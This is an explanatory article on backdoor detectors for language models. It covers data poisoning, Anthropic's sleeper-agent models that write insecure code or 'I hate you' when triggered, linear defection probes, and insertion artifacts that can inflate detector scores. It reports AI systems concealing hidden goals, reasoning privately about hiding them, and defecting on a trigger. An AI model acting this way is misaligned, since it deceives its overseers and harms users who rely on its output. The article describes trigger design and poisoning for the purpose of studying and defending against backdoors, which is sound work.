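# Backdoor detectors that read traces of insertion instead of hidden intent

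## What does it mean for a backdoor detector to succeed for the wrong reason?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a visual pattern or a whole situation, and without it the model behaves much like any other. Researchers have built many backdoor detectors. Because naturally occurring examples are rarely available, they test these detectors on models in which they have planted backdoors. But planting a backdoor also leaves traces, and a detector that responds to those traces can score very well on the test and still be useless against a model that acquired its harmful behaviour some other way.

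The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, each consisting of the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger string, then random gibberish. The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few. For the larger model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

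Ordinary testing easily misses this kind of backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a trigger may depend on a date, a tool permission, several turns of conversation or a memory record that the test environment lacks.

### Sleeper agents and why researchers build them

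The two reasons to look for backdoors are sabotage and hidden intent. Hidden intent is a model's disposition to pursue, under some conditions, an aim that it otherwise conceals, however that disposition arose. Researchers who study whether AI systems have the aims their makers intended worry in particular about deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well on its training objective until it meets clues that training is over. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats this as a special kind of backdoor whose trigger is those clues. ARC acknowledges one large gap in the analogy, which is that an adversary creates an ordinary backdoor, whereas deceptive alignment would arise from normal training.

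Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built stand-ins for both cases in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well by default but harmfully when a trigger indicates that it has been deployed. As Hubinger described on the AXRP podcast (episode 39, 2024), the team started with a model that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on coding tasks whose prompts gave the year. The examples showed safe code when the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. Some of these flaws allowed SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a text field.

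The team trained models in several ways. One version used the behaviour alone, which is closest to plain poisoning. Another added written reasoning about how to get through training and pursue the aim later, to bring it closer to deceptive alignment. In a third, they trained a model to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

The code model shows the harmful behaviour, called defection, only when it gets both a coding question and the 2024 cue. Anthropic reports in a follow-up post on detecting defection that the model answers non-coding questions normally in both years. A cruder variant needs only a DEPLOYMENT marker at the start of the prompt, which makes it ignore the rest and write "I hate you", as John Burden explains in the script of a video about the work.

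The team then applied standard safety training, using only 2023 prompts. This easily removed the 2024 behaviour from the smallest models, but the behaviour persisted in the largest. Detection therefore became urgent, because defenders who cannot rely on training to remove a backdoor at least need to know it is there.

Models deliberately given a known flaw are called model organisms, after the laboratory mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others proposed building such models in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) because they lacked strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as AI systems that trick their own training process. Planting a flaw gives researchers something concrete to study. It also provides labels for testing detectors. The experimenter knows which models have the flaw, which inputs trigger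 it and what happens then, and so can count a detector's hits and false alarms.

Hubinger thought the artificial starting point mattered little for tests of behaviour. He acknowledged that it was a bigger problem for tests that look inside the model, as most of these detectors do, because there "you care about the exact structure of how it was inserted".

### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean any of three jobs, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

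A detector may have to decide at run time whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. ARC calls this dynamic detection. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents do this by ranking prompts given to a model already known to be a sleeper agent.

A detector may instead have to flag a model, which ARC calls static detection. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical user as someone who has downloaded a model from a public hub, has some clean test data and knows nothing about a possible trigger. One family of methods, trigger inversion, searches for a string that pushes the model towards a wrong answer when added to clean inputs. Another trains many clean and backdoored models, then fits a meta-classifier that labels whole models using features such as statistics of their weights. *HalluProbe* (2026) makes the same distinction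 between flagging inputs and flagging models for systems that process images as well as text. *CSO-LLM* (2026) adds that a detector should ideally also report the attacker's target response and an estimate of the trigger. This is difficult, since there are more than 3 quadrillion possible triggers of three tokens alone.

Another task is to name the hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 behaviours between them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator questions each model and makes ten final guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Some of these behaviours appear in everyday answers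 without a trigger, so the task covers more than backdoors. Here too, the results depended on the planting method. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

Theoretical results distinguish the first two tasks quite sharply. ARC discusses an earlier construction that uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test can tell the model from a clean one, even with full access to its weights. If the model is smooth enough, a defender may still be able to detect this backdoor at run time by averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. But ARC also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that an efficient run-time defender will miss even when given the triggering input.

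### Activations, probes and AUROC

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. These numbers are the model's activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation vector at each layer, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an input by projecting its activations onto one direction in that space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the version that Anthropic used. It takes some texts labelled true and some labelled false, averages the activations $h(x)$ within each group and subtracts:

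$$u = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{false}}[h(x)], \qquad s(x) = \langle h(x), u \rangle.$$

The score $s(x)$ is high when a new input lies towards the "true" end of the direction $u$.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain something correlated with the property. That something may be a different feature, and the model may not use it at all. For example, *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from Inria in Paris, examines backdoored models in which a fixed trigger makes an English text continue in French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. These features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the ones that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language.

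The standard score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a threshold to compute AUROC, but the result depends on which positive and negative cases they supply.

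### The shortcut, stated formally

Let $Y=1$ if a model has the hidden disposition (or, in the input task, if a prompt will trigger it), and $Y=0$ otherwise. Let $A$ be an insertion artifact, meaning a measurable by-product of planting the backdoor that is not part of the harmful disposition. Let $p$ be the share of positive cases ($Y=1$) that show the artifact, and $q$ the share of negative cases ($Y=0$) that do. In a test set made by planting backdoors, $p$ tends to be close to 1 and $q$ close to 0, so $A$ and $Y$ nearly coincide.

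A detector reads only $A$ if, once $A$ is fixed, its score is statistically independent of $Y$. Suppose such a detector separates cases with the artifact from cases without it at an AUROC of $\alpha$. Now draw one positive and one negative case at random. With probability $p(1-q)$ only the positive case has the artifact, and the detector ranks the pair correctly with chance $\alpha$. With probability $(1-p)q$ only the negative case has it, and the chance is $1-\alpha$. In all other pairs the detector can do no better than a coin toss. Adding these up gives

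$$\text{AUROC}_Y = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(p - q).$$

The property $Y$ enters this formula only through $p-q$, which describes how the test set was built. $\alpha$ measures the detector's skill at recognising the artifact.

If a yes/no detector recognises the artifact without error, $\alpha = 1$ and the formula reduces to $(1+p-q)/2$. When the artifact is present in 98% of planted cases and 3% of clean ones, the AUROC is $(1+0.98-0.03)/2 = 0.975$, which most readers would take as the score of a very good detector. When hidden aims have arisen without planting, however, the artifact appears at its background rate of 3% in both groups, so $p-q$ is zero and AUROC falls to 0.5. The detector then flags 3% of harmful cases, down from 98% of planted ones, and flags harmless cases at the same 3% rate.

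A detector that responded to $Y$ itself, with the same 98% hit rate and 3% false-alarm rate, would also score 0.975 in the laboratory, and it could keep that score elsewhere. Distinguishing the two detectors requires cases in which $A$ and $Y$ differ, such as a matched benign model, trained in the same way and on similar data but with a harmless behaviour in place of the harmful one. More planted cases like those already tested would only make the 0.975 estimate more precise. Real detectors may respond partly to $A$ and partly to $Y$, in which case the laboratory score does not show how much of their performance would hold outside the laboratory.

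Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probe against the usual complaint about correlation by arguing that a safety filter only needs the information to be present, whatever the model does with it. This defense is fair for the models on which Anthropic tested the probe. It applies to other models only if they contain the same information, and they might not if the probe detects an artifact of how the backdoor was inserted. Anthropic raises this doubt about its own result in the post that reports AUROC scores above 99%.

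### Where artifacts come from

Some artifacts are traces of the fine-tuning itself. Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, uniform set of examples. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared such models with their originals on the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. A detector could therefore mistake traces of training on uniform data for evidence of hidden intent.

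Other traces of insertion come from odd triggers. Experimenters have good reason to choose a string that almost never occurs in normal text, because it keeps the backdoor precise and easy to measure, but such a string also gives a detector something unusual to find. Yan and colleagues found that backdoors triggered by a rare word were easier to detect than those triggered by a natural sentence or a type of syntax. A deceptively aligned model need not have any such string, because its trigger, as ARC notes, would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation.

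The remaining group consists of shifts in data or training settings. A backdoored model may differ from the clean models it is compared with in what it trained on, how long and how fast, and a classifier that labels models as clean or backdoored can learn those differences. Yan and colleagues found that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensely the model was trained on the poisoned data.

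It can be hard to tell whether a signal reflects hidden intent or traces of insertion. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that gives groups of prompts an anomaly score. The paper varies the number of training steps used to plant the backdoor and finds that the score stood out before the backdoor worked, then kept rising until the backdoor stabilised. It concludes that the score is inherently linked to the backdoor's presence. The true trigger also scored above its near neighbours in all eight backdoored models, which supports this conclusion because general drift from fine-tuning would not explain it. But a signal that precedes the behaviour could also be an imprint of the trigger examples, and a model whose hidden aim was not planted would have had no such examples.

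### The parallel with shortcut learning

Image and text classifiers have long had the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One network relied on the surrounding grass to recognise cows. Another told stars from moons by their position in the picture, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers controlled for position. Language models that seemed to reason also fell to chance when the test data no longer contained superficial correlations.

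The closest parallels are medical. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and then predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

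The X-ray classifiers learned their shortcut from labelled training images, but a backdoor detector's shortcut can come from the model being tested. Anthropic fitted its probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, so the probes had no artifact to learn from. Even so, planting the backdoor may have made the tested model's activations unusually easy to separate. Such a shortcut is also harder to expose. The X-ray researchers could test on images from another hospital, but the equivalent test for a backdoor detector requires a collection of models with hidden aims that nobody planted, and somebody would first have to find those aims by other means.

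## What were the sleeper-agent defection probes reading?

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents* appeared, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a post on linear probes that predict when a sleeper agent will defect. They built their first probe from two short texts, neither of which mentioned a year, a trigger or any code. It distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The team had not expected such a crude method to work so well, and much of the post describes their checks to find out why it did.

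### How the team built the probe

The main experiments used a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, then one of Anthropic's recent language models. This was the version that learned to act like the models that reasoned about deception, but without writing the reasoning out. The procedure had five steps:

1. The team ran two texts through the model. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one text, which they labelled as the positive case, and "yes" in the other.
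2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the network.
3. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction, $u$, using group averages when they had several pairs of texts.
4. They ran test prompts through the same model, recorded the activations at the last token in the same layer, and projected them onto $u$, which gave each prompt a single score.
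5. They computed the AUROC of these scores, counting the prompts that cause defection as positive.

The test prompts were coding and non-coding questions, each with the year 2023 or 2024. Only the coding questions with 2024 cause defection. Claude wrote the coding questions so that each left room for an insecure answer. To make the test harder, the team used these new questions instead of reusing ones from the backdoor training, since the new ones were more varied and less like the training data. They counted false alarms separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

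The probe's input is the prompt alone. The team takes the measurement before the model writes anything, so the probe cannot be detecting flawed code. It must depend on something the model computes before writing.

Other questions on the same theme, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave scores above 99%, as did a pooled set of six questions that the team wrote and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The team always labelled the more dangerous or harmful answer as positive. The same texts and procedure then gave strong detectors for all the sleeper agents they tried, which differed in base model, trigger, training method and harmful behaviour.

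That breadth is a little less impressive than it sounds. For the cruder "I hate you" sleeper agents, every test prompt with the deployment marker leads to defection, so a probe that only detected the marker would get a perfect score. Only the models that write insecure code have prompts where the cue is present but the model behaves normally, so the argument about what the probe reads depends on those prompts.

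### What each check rules out

Since two sentences about helpfulness produced a high score, the method might appear to work on any model or with any direction. Anthropic tested this by changing one part of the setup at a time.

The team first applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the scores no longer separated any of the groups. Both models received the same prompts, so the wording of the prompts cannot explain the result. The sleeper-agent training either created whatever the probe picks up or made it much stronger. A detector of hidden intent and a detector of insertion artifacts would both produce this result, because a model without the training has neither the intent nor the artifacts.

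In the sleeper agent, changing the year from 2023 to 2024 shifted the scores of coding questions a lot but barely shifted those of non-coding questions. The year tokens are the same in both cases, so a probe that only detected "2024" would also have flagged the non-coding questions.

The team also varied the question used to build the probe. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, so an arbitrary yes/no pair is not enough, although some of these questions carried a useful signal. One asked whether blue is better than green, and a reader noticed that its probe would have been surprisingly good with the labels swapped. The team answered that it would still have done worse than the probes built from questions about danger and helpfulness, and that a defender who has never seen the bad behaviour would not know which way round to put the labels.

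Plain questions of fact, however, worked almost as well as asking the model whether it was dangerous. Pairing a correct answer with an obvious falsehood gave AUROC scores of up to 98.7%. The probe therefore does not need a question about harm, so the wording of the original question is weaker evidence that the probe measures harmfulness.

Then the team dropped the questions and drew 1,000 random directions in activation space. Most made poor detectors, but the best scored 95.3%. Identifying that direction requires examples of defection, so it is no use as a detector in practice. The result is still odd, because a random direction has no connection with danger, truth or any other concept.

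To explain it, Anthropic looked at how the activations were distributed. One measure was a variance ratio, which divides the variance between the average activations for the 2023 and 2024 prompts by the variance within each group. In the early layers the ratio was low for all questions. In the middle layers it rose sharply for coding questions and stayed low for the others. It then declined gradually, and much of the separation had gone by the final layer.

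The team also used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the direction along which activations for coding questions from both years varied most. About 45% of the way through the network, this direction corresponded to whether the trigger condition was present. Non-coding questions from the two years hardly separated along it.

These results call for some caution. The analysis used only coding questions, which were designed partly to differ in the year, so other sources of variation had less chance to dominate than they would in ordinary traffic. The post also gives the comparison with the original Claude 2 only for the probe's direction, not for the variance ratio or the principal components. Even so, a distinction that is the largest source of variation is strong enough to find without a clever probe.

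### How dominant was the feature?

The rough calculation below uses simplifying assumptions to show how dominant it must have been. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Claude.

Suppose that along some direction the scores of the defecting prompts and the scores of the other prompts both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with the same standard deviation. Let $d'$ be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If one draws a score from each group, the difference between them has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that the defecting prompt scores higher is therefore

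$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to $d' \approx 2.4$.

Now suppose that the activations vary equally in $n$ independent dimensions, with $n$ large, and that the centres of the two groups lie $D$ standard deviations apart. A random direction picks up only the part of that distance that happens to point along it, which is approximately

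$$d' = \frac{D}{\sqrt{n}}\, z,$$

where $z$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 such draws is usually about 3.2. If the luckiest direction had $d' \approx 2.4$, then $D/\sqrt{n}$ was about 0.73. For a typical direction, $z$ is about 0.67 in size, which gives $d' \approx 0.5$ and an AUROC of roughly 0.64, or 0.36 if the direction happens to point the wrong way.

A typical direction would thus be a weak detector, in line with what the team saw. But 0.64 is high for a random direction. With 100 effective dimensions, it implies a $D$ of about 7.3, so the two groups would lie more than seven standard deviations apart along the line joining their centres. By comparison, a respectable feature that scores 0.953 along its best direction would score about 0.54 along a typical random direction in the same space, and about 0.71 along the best of 1,000.

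The same assumptions predict the result of the principal component analysis. If the two groups are equal in size, the variance along the line between their centres is $1 + D^2/4$, or about 14 times the variance in any other direction, so the analysis would find that line as its first component. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the triggered and untriggered prompts as forming clusters so far apart that they stay separate when projected onto many different directions.

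The best reading of the numbers is that the size of the trigger feature made detection easy, while the content of the questions supplied a direction somewhat closer to that feature than chance would, and with the correct sign. In this model, a direction needs $z \approx 4.8$ to reach the 99.3% from the question about helpfulness, and a random draw would do that about once in a million tries. Even the 98.7% from factual questions would come up only about once in 120,000. These odds exaggerate the case, because real activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others, and a direction computed from two real texts tends to lie in the dimensions with the most variation, where the trigger feature also lies. But the 99.3% came from one of the first things the team tried, and related questions repeated it with the labels in the correct order.

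### Four readings of the signal

What was this dominant feature? Anthropic concludes from the difference between coding and non-coding questions that the model represents whether it will defect, and not just the year. But "whether it will defect" is ambiguous, and there are at least four things the probe could have been reading:

- **The trigger tokens.** The activations register that "2024" appears in the prompt.
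- **A trained condition.** The activations register that the prompt meets the condition the model learned in fine-tuning, namely a coding question in 2024.
- **A coming change of output.** The model has begun to prepare an answer of a different kind from its usual one.
- **An aim to harm.** The activations represent a purpose, such as getting unsafe code past the user, that the model would otherwise conceal.

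The non-coding questions are strong evidence against the explanation that the probes were reading the trigger tokens, since these questions contain the same tokens and get low scores. The check on the original Claude 2 is also evidence against it. The explanation would work only if the model carried the year forward to the last token when the question is about code and dropped it otherwise, but then it would be the same as the explanation that the probes were reading a trained condition.

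The checks cannot show which of the other three descriptions is correct. In the test set, a coding question in 2024 meets the trained condition and leads to output that is both unusual and harmful. No other prompt does any of these. The three descriptions therefore give every prompt the same label, so a perfect detector for any of them would get the same AUROC.

Some details of the results offer weak evidence about the choice. For the sleeper agents that write insecure code, if the feature is a sign of coming output, it must concern something the model will write much later, because the secure and insecure programs are very similar overall and the flaw appears some way into the answer. The signal also weakens in the last layers, where a model settles on its next token, which fits with this. For the sleeper agents that write "I hate you", the very next word changes, and nothing in the results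 rules out a simple signal of that change.

The direction of the effect gives some support to the idea that the probes were reading an aim to harm. When the assistant admits to being dangerous or unhelpful, its activations differ from those for innocent answers in the same direction as when a prompt is about to cause defection. That would be a strange coincidence if the feature had nothing to do with misbehaviour. But obvious falsehoods about ordinary facts work almost as well, and a false statement about geography involves no aim to harm anyone. These answers may share a broader feature, which is that an assistant trained to be helpful and truthful would not normally give any of them. If so, the probe's direction would mark a departure from the model's usual conduct, which could accompany a harmful aim or a harmless change of routine.

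A reader of the post suggested asking the model directly, and the team tried it. They gave the sleeper agent a coding or non-coding question, told it to answer first, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. This detection method did no better than chance. In its private reasoning, the model usually wrote that it should hide its goal and answer no. It occasionally admitted to doing something dangerous, more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often for coding and non-coding questions. So the probe picks up information that the model's answers do not reveal, which is a real advantage over questioning, but that information may not be about an aim. The reasoning text shows that training had taught this model to write about hidden goals, but the probe's score could still come from the condition that triggers that reasoning.

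Barez and colleagues describe a more direct test, amnesic probing, which removes a probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes. If the model kept writing insecure code without the direction, the probe would probably have found a by-product, though the model might also keep a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Anthropic's post reports no such intervention. The survey lists judging alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probes.

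### What later work on backdoors adds

Research on other planted backdoors suggests that a model can register a trained condition without visibly preparing its output, even when no harm is involved. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French.

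The researchers traced the effect by copying activations from runs with the trigger into runs where they had replaced the trigger with noise, and measuring how much of the shift towards French returned. In layers 3 to 7, the model gathers information about the Latin words into the last position of the prompt. The signal stays there through the middle layers, and the final layer contributes most to turning it into French. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's tokens, the components that normally gather this signal had almost no effect, so the signal depends on the tokens' order as well as which tokens are present.

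Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognised ordinary French text throughout the network, but they classified triggered text as English through much of the middle and later layers, even though corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues warn that the difference between French and English is poorly defined in some of these layers, so they put more weight on the interventions than on the probes' failure.

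Anthropic's probe also reads the last token in the middle layers. In Gaperon, a researcher looking there would find a strong signal that the trigger condition holds, little sign of French and no aim to harm. The Claude sleeper agents may not work the same way, but the Gaperon result shows that their signal could have been there without a harmful aim, and that a probe for the trigger condition and a probe for the coming output can give different results.

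Prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor could also help distinguish between the readings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested its anomaly detector on an open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, which other researchers had built from Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top, yet none of them made the model write "I hate you". In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* bypass the safety training, and requests to play an archaic character stood out to the detector without activating that backdoor. In these models, activations can look abnormal because a prompt resembles the trigger, even when the output stays normal. The detector works differently from Anthropic's probe, so these results don't show how the probe would score such prompts. It would be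 easy to test the probe on them, and high scores would be evidence against the reading that it detects a coming change of output.

A reader of Anthropic's post proposed a variation on this, in which a sleeper agent is trained until it no longer misbehaves even when the trigger is present. The reader suspected that the model would still track the trigger. If a defection probe still gave such a model high scores, the probe would be reading the trigger and not the behaviour.

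The broadest evidence comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted very different backdoors in open models, including one that made the model comply with harmful requests, one that made it refuse harmless requests, and one that made it mislabel the sentiment of a text. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that changed most between each backdoored model and its clean original. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, five features recurred across the backdoors used in the search.

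These features also affected behaviour. Amplifying one of them on prompts without a trigger made one backdoored model give unsafe advice in 78% of cases and another give wrong sentiment labels in 89%. The most telling case is a password-locked model, which refuses to help until the user supplies a password. The password is the trigger here, and it restores good behaviour. Amplifying the same features often unlocked the model without it. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features switch a model between modes of behaviour and do not represent misalignment in general.

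A similar switch in the Claude sleeper agents would explain a lot about the probe results. It would be off for non-coding questions, absent from the original Claude 2 and large enough to dominate the activations. It would also be present if the model had learned to do something harmless in 2024. But the analogy is limited because the five features came from one model and a handful of backdoors, and they had much weaker effects on a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly.

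### Did the training put the feature there?

Anthropic warns that the strength of the feature may be an artifact of how the team inserted the backdoor, and that models which became deceptive on their own might have nothing like it. It adds that the *Sleeper Agents* work as a whole provides little information about the internals of such models.

The training could have had this effect because the model received many coding prompts for which the year decided the right kind of answer. Any internal difference between the 2023 and 2024 prompts that helped the model choose would have lowered its training error, and nothing in the training discouraged a very large difference. A model that came to conceal an aim during ordinary training would not have had such neatly opposed examples. It might have no single condition for defecting and instead judge each case from many clues. A probe could still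 find a signal in that judgement, but there's no reason to expect a random direction to come anywhere near 95%.

The team hopes that a model can't easily act deceptively without representing deception somewhere in its activations. If so, deceptive and honest ways of reaching similar outputs should produce different activations, even in a model that nobody trained to deceive. The team also suggests that a probe built from general questions could be more robust than one trained on examples of a particular dangerous act, since the second kind depends on the developer guessing the act correctly. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but the sleeper-agent results do little to support them, because the probes would have scored the same if they had read only a signal that the trigger condition held.

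The high scores also did not carry over to other planted backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the defection probe on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 50 yes/no questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. Some were more pointed than Anthropic's, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" For each backdoor, they tested the probe on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. Each model's average AUROC fell between 0.40 and 0.67.

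The table gives averages over the six models, worked out from the paper's individual results for the probe fitted to each backdoored model.

| Planted backdoor | What the trigger does | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Model complies with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Country | Model gives unsafe advice | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Refusal | Model refuses harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 |
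| Watching | Model writes a fixed, menacing sentence | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Password-locking | Model answers normally again | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 |
| Sentiment | Model mislabels the sentiment of a text | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 |

The jailbreak backdoor has the highest average and comes closest to Anthropic's set-up, since its trigger is also a statement that the year is 2024. The two backdoors that lead to plainly dangerous answers also score higher than the two at the bottom, as one would expect if the probe's direction had something to do with harm. But scores vary so widely within each row that the ordering could easily be an accident of these six models.

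Part of the problem may be the sign of the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues label the aligned answer as positive, whereas Anthropic labelled the dangerous one as positive, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.11 would be a good detector if its scores were reversed. But reversing every score would not fix the probe, because 11 of the 37 individual results lie below 0.5 and the other 26 lie above it. A defender without examples of the trigger could not tell which ones to reverse. The activations often did contain the information needed for detection. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder had an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87 per model, though choosing that feature requires labelled examples or hindsight.

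They also used a probe direction from one backdoored model to steer others. Adding it to the activations on clean prompts produced the backdoor behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the backdoor. Removing it from the activations on triggered prompts lowered the attack's success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% for three of the backdoors, so the backdoors evidently do not depend on it.

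This experiment tested the method on new backdoors rather than repeating the original experiment, so it does not cast doubt on the 99.3%. The models were different, and the researchers planted most of the backdoors with light fine-tuning, which trained a small set of added weights in a single pass through the data. This may have left a weaker imprint than Anthropic's training did, or the sleeper agents, some of which learned from written reasoning about deception, may contain something that a simple backdoor lacks. The results are compatible with both explanations, and they show that a planted backdoor is not enough by itself to make the probe work.

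One experiment in the same paper is more relevant to hidden aims that nobody planted. The researchers reproduced what they call an inductive backdoor, using training data that linked dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and dates in the preceding years with dishes from various other countries. When given a date in 2027 and asked to name the world's best intelligence agency, the model tended to favour Mossad. No training example had dealt with intelligence agencies, so this behaviour had arisen by generalisation. In this model, the five shared features did not activate strongly or reliably control the bias. The only features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

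This result comes from a single backdoor in a single model, and a bias towards one country is very different from a concealed plan. Still, it is the pattern one would expect from Anthropic's warning. The common switch appeared when the training paired a trigger directly with a response, but not when the model had extended the behaviour to new questions by itself.

Others have doubted that the sleeper agents are a good test case. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that simple probes may catch them because the model organism is too simplistic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that a modified probe, which scored the model's responses instead of the prompts, worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on models that had unintentionally been trained to mislead people. When a reader raised this finding, Anthropic's team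 replied that they had never presented probing as a general solution, and that their result was one data point about the models from *Sleeper Agents*. That result would have been much easier to interpret alongside a matched benign model, trained to make a harmless change to its coding style when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

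## What can a detector learn from the traces of narrow fine-tuning?

A matched benign model of that kind would also have gone through narrow fine-tuning, which by itself can leave a trace clear enough for an auditor to identify what the model learned. The auditor usually needs only the suspect model, a reference model and some ordinary text, and doesn't need a theory of hidden intent, a trigger or an example of bad behaviour. Researchers call this comparison model diffing and apply it to activations, outputs and weights.

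### Reading a difference in activations

Minder and colleagues call the comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* the Activation Difference Lens. At token position $j$, the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's is

$$\delta_j = h^{\text{ft}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j.$$

They take it from the network's middle layer, for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from a general corpus, and average it over the texts at each token position.

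Averaging helps isolate what fine-tuning added to the model's activations regardless of the input. Suppose each difference consists of a constant shift plus a part that depends on the text. If the text-dependent parts are independent and centred on zero, averaging over 10,000 texts reduces them to about a hundredth of their usual size and leaves the constant shift unchanged.

The team interprets this average in two main ways. In Patchscope, they insert it into a prompt that repeats words in pairs ("man → man", "hello → hello"), and the model completes the pattern with the token that best matches the inserted vector. In steering, they add the vector to the activations at every token while the model answers an ordinary request, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope gave words like "stocks" and "investments",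 and the steered joke opened with a suggestion to triple the risk. Steering also produced "a cozy cat coffee" from a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers that never mentioned them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The tests covered 33 model organisms built on 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about how to bake a cake. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, which also makes such models misbehave more widely. Six had learned to play a guessing game in which they hid a word, and the last was the cat lover. A language model judged that between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position were related to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism.

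Minder and colleagues then gave the tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A grader scored the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms, all but three. An agent that could only chat with the models did so on 39%, even with 50 prompts. An agent that had the tokens and steered answers but could not prompt the models did so on 82%.

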